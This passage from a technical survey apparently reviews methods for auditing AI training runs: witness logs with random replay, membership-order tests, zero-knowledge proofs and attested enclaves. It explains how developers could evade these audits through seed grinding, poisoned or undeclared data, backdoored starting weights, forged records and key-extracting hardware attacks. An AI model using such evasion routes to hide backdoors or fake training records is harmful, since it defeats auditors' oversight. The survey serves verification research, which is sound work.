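Liu and Sharma avoid storing and moving checkpoints by doing the replay during training, on the developer's own machine. A separate program runs beside the training program and writes a record, called a witness, for every step. The auditor reads the records afterwards and doesn't need hardware comparable to the developer's.

At each step, the program does the following:

1. It records short summaries of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch before the step.
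2. The training program carries out the step, and the witness program records summaries of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The witness program hashes everything so far to get a random number, which decides whether to check this step. In the experiments it checked 1% of steps.
4. If it checks the step, it restores the earlier state, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

Each record includes the hash of the previous one and a signature made with a key that the program uses once and then replaces. Nobody can remove or change a record later without breaking the chain. The developer can't cheat only on unchecked steps, because the steps to check are chosen after it has committed to the result. The system also limits the size of the training program, since a developer could otherwise hide undeclared data in the code.

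Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long, so Liu and Sharma first multiply them by a fixed random matrix that turns each row of weights into a few numbers, which they call a sketch. For example, a row of two weights, (1, 2), and the random direction (0.6, 0.8) give the sketch 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Changing the first weight to 1.5 changes the sketch to 2.5. To keep it at 2.2, a cheat has to change both weights, for example to (1.8, 1.4). In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers per row, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. Anyone who has the finished model can recompute its sketch and look for it in the records.

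The records also contain hashes of every passage of a certain length in the training text, so an auditor can check whether a test question was in the declared data. As with a Merkle tree, this search finds only exact copies. The replays make it risky for the developer to train on undeclared data.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model of 2.02 billion weights split across two graphics chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These favourable figures come from setups where the chips spend much of their time exchanging data, which leaves time for the extra copying. The measurements also covered only 100 million tokens of training.

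With 1% of steps checked, the system almost always detected data that the team had added, removed or swapped, in any amount that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. However, the team spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them as easy as possible to detect. The formula for random replay still applies, so a single false step would escape detection 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma write that a cheat would need about 100 complete runs to get past the checks by luck, which is right for a cheat with about 460 false steps but too high for one with fewer.

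The guarantee is also weaker for direct edits to the weights than for undeclared data. Training on different data normally changes the optimiser state, which the program compares in full whenever it checks a step. If someone edits only the weights and keeps the sketch unchanged, the proof relies on comparing one randomly chosen weight. The chance of detecting an edit to one weight in a thousand would then be only about 1 in 100,000 per step. In practice, such edits seem hard to make. The team used an optimiser to search for hidden changes to a model with 100 million weights, and the sketch detected every one that meaningfully changed the model's output.

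### The program the developer can't forge

All of this assumes that the developer can't tamper with the witness program, although it runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program to make it hard to extract the signing keys or change how it works. A developer who extracted the keys could write a valid record of a run that never took place.

The team tested the protection by giving the program to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asking it to figure out how the program worked and produce a valid but false record. The agent failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the protection is secure, because a developer with a valuable model could put many agents and human experts on the problem for months. Liu and Sharma don't claim that the protection is completely secure, and they mention cryptographic proofs as a slower alternative.

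The random checks also depend on this protection. Without it, a developer could copy the program's memory just before a false step. If the program then chose that step for checking, the developer could restore the copy, alter the batch slightly and try again. A beacon would prevent this, as long as the developer publishes the step's record before the random value appears.

### Reinforcement learning

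Liu and Sharma's system works with any training step that takes weights and data and returns new weights, so in principle it could cover reinforcement learning updates. The records would show that the developer made the stated update from the stated actions, but not that the model produced those actions or that the checker scored them honestly.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes a similar distinction about its own audit of reinforcement learning. The audit puts every action and update into a hash chain, then replays the simulated environment from the recorded seeds. If the results match, nobody has altered the record, and the environment responds as recorded. The match doesn't establish that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

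### Tests that need only the finished model

Sometimes the auditor has neither checkpoints nor records, but does know the order in which a model was supposedly trained on its data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that language models memorize text from late in training better than early text, and that fine-tuning usually doesn't erase the difference. They designed a test based on this finding for a company that suspects someone else of using its model.

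The company samples documents from its training data and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. It subtracts the same measurement taken on an unrelated model, because some texts are easier to predict than others. It calculates the rank correlation between these differences and the documents' positions in training. If the company shuffled its data at random and the suspect model is unrelated, the correlation will be close to zero. With 100,000 documents, a correlation as high as 0.02 would arise by chance only about once in eight billion tries.

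Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. They also tested text without access to the model that wrote it. A few hundred tokens were enough if they reshuffled the data from the last part of the original training, such as the final 1%, and repeated that part several times. Without any retraining, they needed several hundred thousand tokens.

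An auditor could use the same test to check a developer's claimed data order. A strong correlation would be good evidence that the model comes from a run that read the data in that order. It wouldn't rule out extra data, because a model trained on the declared documents could also have been trained on others. Liu and Sharma point out that this whole group of methods has the same limitation.

The probabilities are also valid only if the company fixed its training order without looking at the suspect model. A dishonest company could sort its documents by how probable the suspect model finds them and declare that as its training order, which would give a perfect correlation. Requiring the order to come from a seed would prevent this, but the company could still try many seeds and declare the one that fits best, which is called seed grinding. If it tried all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, it could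 expect to find one whose correlation had a chance probability of about 1 in 4 billion. That would be stronger evidence than the weakest result Kuditipudi and colleagues count as a success.

### A correct replay of a chosen seed

As in the run on eight examples, a replay can show that a developer used a given seed, but not that the developer chose it fairly. The methods described here differ in who decides the random draws.

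| Method | Starting weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Developer | Developer |
| Choi and colleagues | Computed from the data and a 32-bit number the developer picks | Computed in the same way |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Developer, which shares its randomness with the auditor | Developer, which shares its randomness with the auditor |
| *OVIG* | Client | Client |
| Liu and Sharma | Developer; the auditor can inspect them | Developer, which declares each batch |

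Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, because they want the system to work for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. They assume an auditor would notice if a developer had hidden much information in those weights. That assumption is doubtful for backdoors, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some tampered starting weights look random to every feasible test. The system also accepts any batches the developer declares, in any order, so a developer could use the reordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues and still produce a valid witness.

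An auditor can close this gap by requiring the developer to use a seed from a beacon. The auditor then generates the starting weights and the shuffle from that seed. It compares the weights with the ones the developer supplied, and the shuffle with the text hashes in the records. Neither comparison requires any training, so the auditor can check the whole data order instead of a sample.

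## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

To replay training, the auditor must either see the developer's data and weights or trust a program on the developer's own computer, as in Liu and Sharma's system. The developer can avoid both by proving mathematically that the training happened as stated, or by using a processor that signs a report of which code it ran on which inputs.

### One training step as a proof

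A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the statement is that running a specified algorithm on committed data with a committed seed produces the committed weights. The auditor receives the commitments and the proof, but not the data or the weights. Balan and colleagues list three requirements: an honest developer can convince the auditor, nobody can convince the auditor of a false statement, and the auditor learns only that the statement is true.

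The developer proves one gradient step at a time. Take the one-weight model from earlier, which predicts w × x, and train it on the eight examples with seed 7. The auditor knows the Merkle root of the examples, the seed, and commitments to the weight before and after the step. The proof then has to establish four things:

1. The toy generator, started from 7, puts example 2 first.
2. The example used in this step is number 2 under the Merkle root.
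3. The arithmetic is right: p = w × x, e = p − y, g = e × x and 10w′ = 10w − g.
4. The old weight w and the new weight w′ match their commitments.

If example 2 has x = 1 and y = 2 and the weight starts at 0, then p = 0, e = −2, g = −2 and w′ = 0.2. The next step starts from the commitment to 0.2, so the proofs form a chain.

The first line uses the random draws. If the seed is public, the auditor can work out the order without a proof, but if it is secret, the proof has to include the generator's arithmetic. Dropout and privacy noise add more lines, because the developer has to derive every dropped signal and noise value from the seed. If the designers forget a line, the proof still passes but establishes less. Without the first line, for instance, it would pass whichever of the eight examples the developer trained on.

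### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a large model is matrix multiplication (a matrix is a table of numbers). Freivalds' algorithm checks a claimed product C of two matrices A and B without recomputing it. The auditor picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23), and both A(Br) and Cr are (63, 143). If the developer had claimed 23 instead of 22, Cr would be (65, 143) and the test would fail. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the test takes about 800 million multiplications, while recomputing C directly takes 4.4 trillion.

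Proof systems use related shortcuts, but the developer must still commit to the intermediate values, and operations such as exponentials need lookup tables. The shortcuts also require exact arithmetic, because rounding on training chips can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is right. Most systems therefore turn the weights into whole numbers, for instance by storing 0.2 as 200. The proof then covers a different computation from the one training chips normally perform (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

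### What proofs have cost so far

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model because it takes far more computation, carries state from step to step and often involves randomness.

Garg and colleagues published the first measurements in 2023, for logistic regression, which has only one layer. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) reports 72 seconds for one pass through 262,144 records, including the training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about an hour for the commitments and ten minutes for the proof.

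*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proved the training of an image network with 10 million weights. Kaizen folds the proof of each step into the proof of all earlier steps, so the auditor's work doesn't grow with the length of the run. *zkDL* (2023) reports a much faster proof for a network of similar size, but it used graphics chips and its figure covers a single training step.

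Recent systems for language models prove less of the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA (2026) as the first to prove complete steps of LoRA fine-tuning, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. In zkLLMPoT, the developer proves how well a finished model predicts some text, but doesn't prove any of the training. The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks the text.

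| System | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training by logistic regression | About 1,000 | 10 minutes | 350 MB | 30 s |
| *zkDL* | One step on 64 pictures | Over 10 million | Under 1 s | – | – |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One step on 16 pictures, joined to earlier steps | 10 million | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
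| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion | About 250 s | – | – |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step | Not stated | 17–31 s | 4–6 MB for the whole run | Under 0.2 s |
| Liang and colleagues | One prediction pass over 512 tokens, no training | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MB | Under 0.5 s |

Liang and colleagues' times are sums of separate benchmarks on made-up inputs, not timings of a complete proof.

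Their figures still allow a rough estimate for full training at a billion weights. A step of 491,520 tokens, as in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, contains 960 passages of 512 tokens. At 50 seconds per passage, one chip would need 13 hours to prove the predictions alone. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions, which brings the total to 40 hours. The same chip could run the training step in roughly half a minute, so the proof would take several thousand times as long. Proving 18,000 such steps would occupy 1,000 chips for a month.

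The estimate may be too high, since proving many passages together probably takes less computation than proving each separately. It may also be too low, because nobody has timed a proof of the gradients for a full language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

### Verifiable fine-tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for a complete LoRA run. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting model, a Merkle root of the data, and a hash of the rules, such as the learning rates and a maximum share of medical texts. The developer then proves every step and folds the proofs together.

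The team reports that proving each step took 16.8 seconds for small added matrices and 31.2 seconds for matrices twice that size. Folding 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four graphics chips, and a laptop could check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. Converting to whole numbers and other approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%. When the team secretly changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

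These results are hard to assess because the team doesn't name the language model, its size or the proof software. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The larger training set has 200,000 examples, so one pass in batches of 64 takes about 3,100 steps, but the team reports costs for passes of 10,000 steps.

The proof also accepts any new weight within a tolerance of the exact result. The team writes that a cheater can't exploit this because the tolerance applies at every step, but gives no measurements. Attackers did exploit such a tolerance to forge proof-of-learning logs, and the OVIG team did so in test attacks on rival checks.

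### A blueprint for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 for verifying pre-training at the scale of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. The developer first publishes a hash of a private description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network cables also hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to fabricate a run. The auditor later picks steps to check, and the developer recomputes them and proves that the results match the hashes.

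The proof would cover the chips' rounded arithmetic, so Freivalds' shortcut doesn't work. Proving every multiplication in one step would take 1,024 chips about 174 years at the speed the team assumes. For most matrix products, the proof therefore samples only 4,605 random entries from each. If at least 1% of a product's entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰. But if only one entry is wrong in a 2,048 by 16,384 product, the chance of finding it is about 1 in 7,000.

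Most of the blueprint's figures are projections:

| Part of the design | Basis | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable to the last bit | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips | 1.6–8.2% slower |
| Hashing intermediate results | Estimated from early tests | 0.5–1.5% slower |
| Proving one sampled step at 405 billion weights | Projected | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, about $14,000 |
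| A mix of checks for a run of 100,000 steps | Projected | About $326,000 |
| A deployable proof of concept | Projected | About 36 months |

The mix contains 10,610 checks, only ten of which cover a whole step. At least 89% of the steps would therefore get no check. The checks could still detect large lies. If a developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, half the steps would contain undeclared data, and seven random checks would find some of it 99% of the time. To have the same chance of detecting 1% extra data, the auditor would need about 460 checks. A few hundred poisoned documents would probably go unnoticed.

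The team lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet proved the gradient calculation of a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, and a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. Another is that chips sometimes make silent errors. The team expects 100 to 1,000 of them in a run of this size, and a developer could disguise tampering as one. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Because the critical problems are unsolved, 36 months is better read as a goal than a forecast.

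### Hardware that signs what it ran

Many processors can set up an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of the computer, including the operating system, can't read or change. The processor encrypts the enclave's contents and identifies the program by hashing its initial memory. When the program finishes, the processor signs a report containing this hash and any results the program attaches. The chip maker certifies the signing key, so an auditor can check the report remotely.

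Duddu and colleagues use SGX, Intel's enclave technology, to attest claims about datasets, training and finished models. For training, the program inside the enclave reads the data, the settings and the model's design, trains the model, and attaches a record that ties them to the resulting weights. The auditor has to know what the measured program does, because the hardware will also sign the hash of a dishonest program. The auditor also has to check which files the program may read. The software that Duddu and colleagues use to run ordinary programs in an enclave includes the hashes of "trusted" files in the measurement, but lets the program open "allowed" files without any check.

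*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links such reports into a chain from data preparation to deployment. Each program that changes a dataset or model produces a signed record, and a separate service stores the information needed to check it. A verifier can then detect skipped or out-of-order stages. The team tested a prototype by fine-tuning two small language models.

Enclaves slow programs down far less than proofs do. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 10% for models such as Llama 2 on Intel processors. In the verifiable fine-tuning experiments, an enclave around the data sampler and the surrounding software added 3% to 6%. The overhead could be different for a large run on thousands of graphics chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that NVIDIA's current protected mode can't hash the traffic between chips in the same machine fast enough.

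Atlas assumes that some data producers and cloud companies are dishonest, but it excludes physical attacks on the hardware. That is a large exception, because a dishonest company can open its own servers. In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. With WireTap and TEE.fail, they extracted keys that the chips use for attestation. A developer with such a key could sign a report of a training run that never happened. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access.

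### What the auditor has to trust

With a proof, the auditor relies on a mathematical assumption and a correct list of conditions instead of trusting the developer's computers. Liang and colleagues' system depends on the difficulty of the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which also protects the secret number in Dual_EC_DRBG. Some proof systems need a trusted party to generate public starting values, as Balan and colleagues explain. Anyone who kept the secret numbers behind those values could forge proofs, so the auditor has to ask whether the trusted party destroyed them, as with the secret number behind the point Q. Systems without such a setup avoid this problem.

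Outsiders can examine the conditions and the checking program line by line, but they can't do the same with a chip. With attested hardware, the auditor has to trust the maker's design, the secrecy of its signing keys, and whoever guards the building. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider and worries about the provider's employees may find that acceptable. Two rival governments would find it much harder to accept, since the chip maker is subject to the laws of one of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise a similar objection and estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy, but the weaker version of their design also relies on attested network cards.

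For now, only attested hardware can cover a complete large training run with tolerable overhead. Guards, cameras and seals on the servers would address its main weakness better than more software would. An auditor could combine the two methods, accepting signed hardware reports for every step and requiring cryptographic proofs for a few steps chosen at random.

### Harmless data and fairly drawn seeds

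Neither method establishes that the data is harmless. A poisoned web page can be processed in an enclave or covered by a proof like any other page. Duddu and colleagues therefore rely on outside certifiers for facts such as where a dataset came from. In the blueprint, a developer could also prove that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of a random sample of the data. This would limit the total amount of unwanted material, but the sample would usually miss 250 poisoned documents among a billion.

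The survey describes a more flexible approach, in which the developer first proves that the committed model came from the committed data, and auditors can later ask for the result of any function of the two. For example, they could ask how many documents contain a suspicious phrase, but they have to know what to look for.

The proofs also need a condition on the seed. In the blueprint, the seeds are part of the private description of the training procedure, so the auditor sees only a hash and can't tell whether the developer used a conventional seed such as 42. The proofs take the committed starting weights as given instead of recomputing them from a seed. A developer could therefore commit to starting weights that contain the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues and pass every check.

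Closing this gap would take little computation. If the seed came from a beacon pulse published after the commitment to the data and code, and a counter-based generator produced the starting weights, the auditor could pick 4,605 of them in each layer and ask for a proof that each follows from the seed. At the blueprint's assumed speed, the proof would take a single chip less than a minute per layer. This check would catch the cosine-network backdoor, which changes practically every weight in the first layer.

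An enclave can draw its own seed so that the developer cannot choose it. But the developer can stop and restart the program, then keep only the signed report of the run it likes best. Each report would be genuine, but none would contain evidence of the other runs. Every start should therefore follow the rules for restarted runs, with a new beacon pulse and an entry in a public log.
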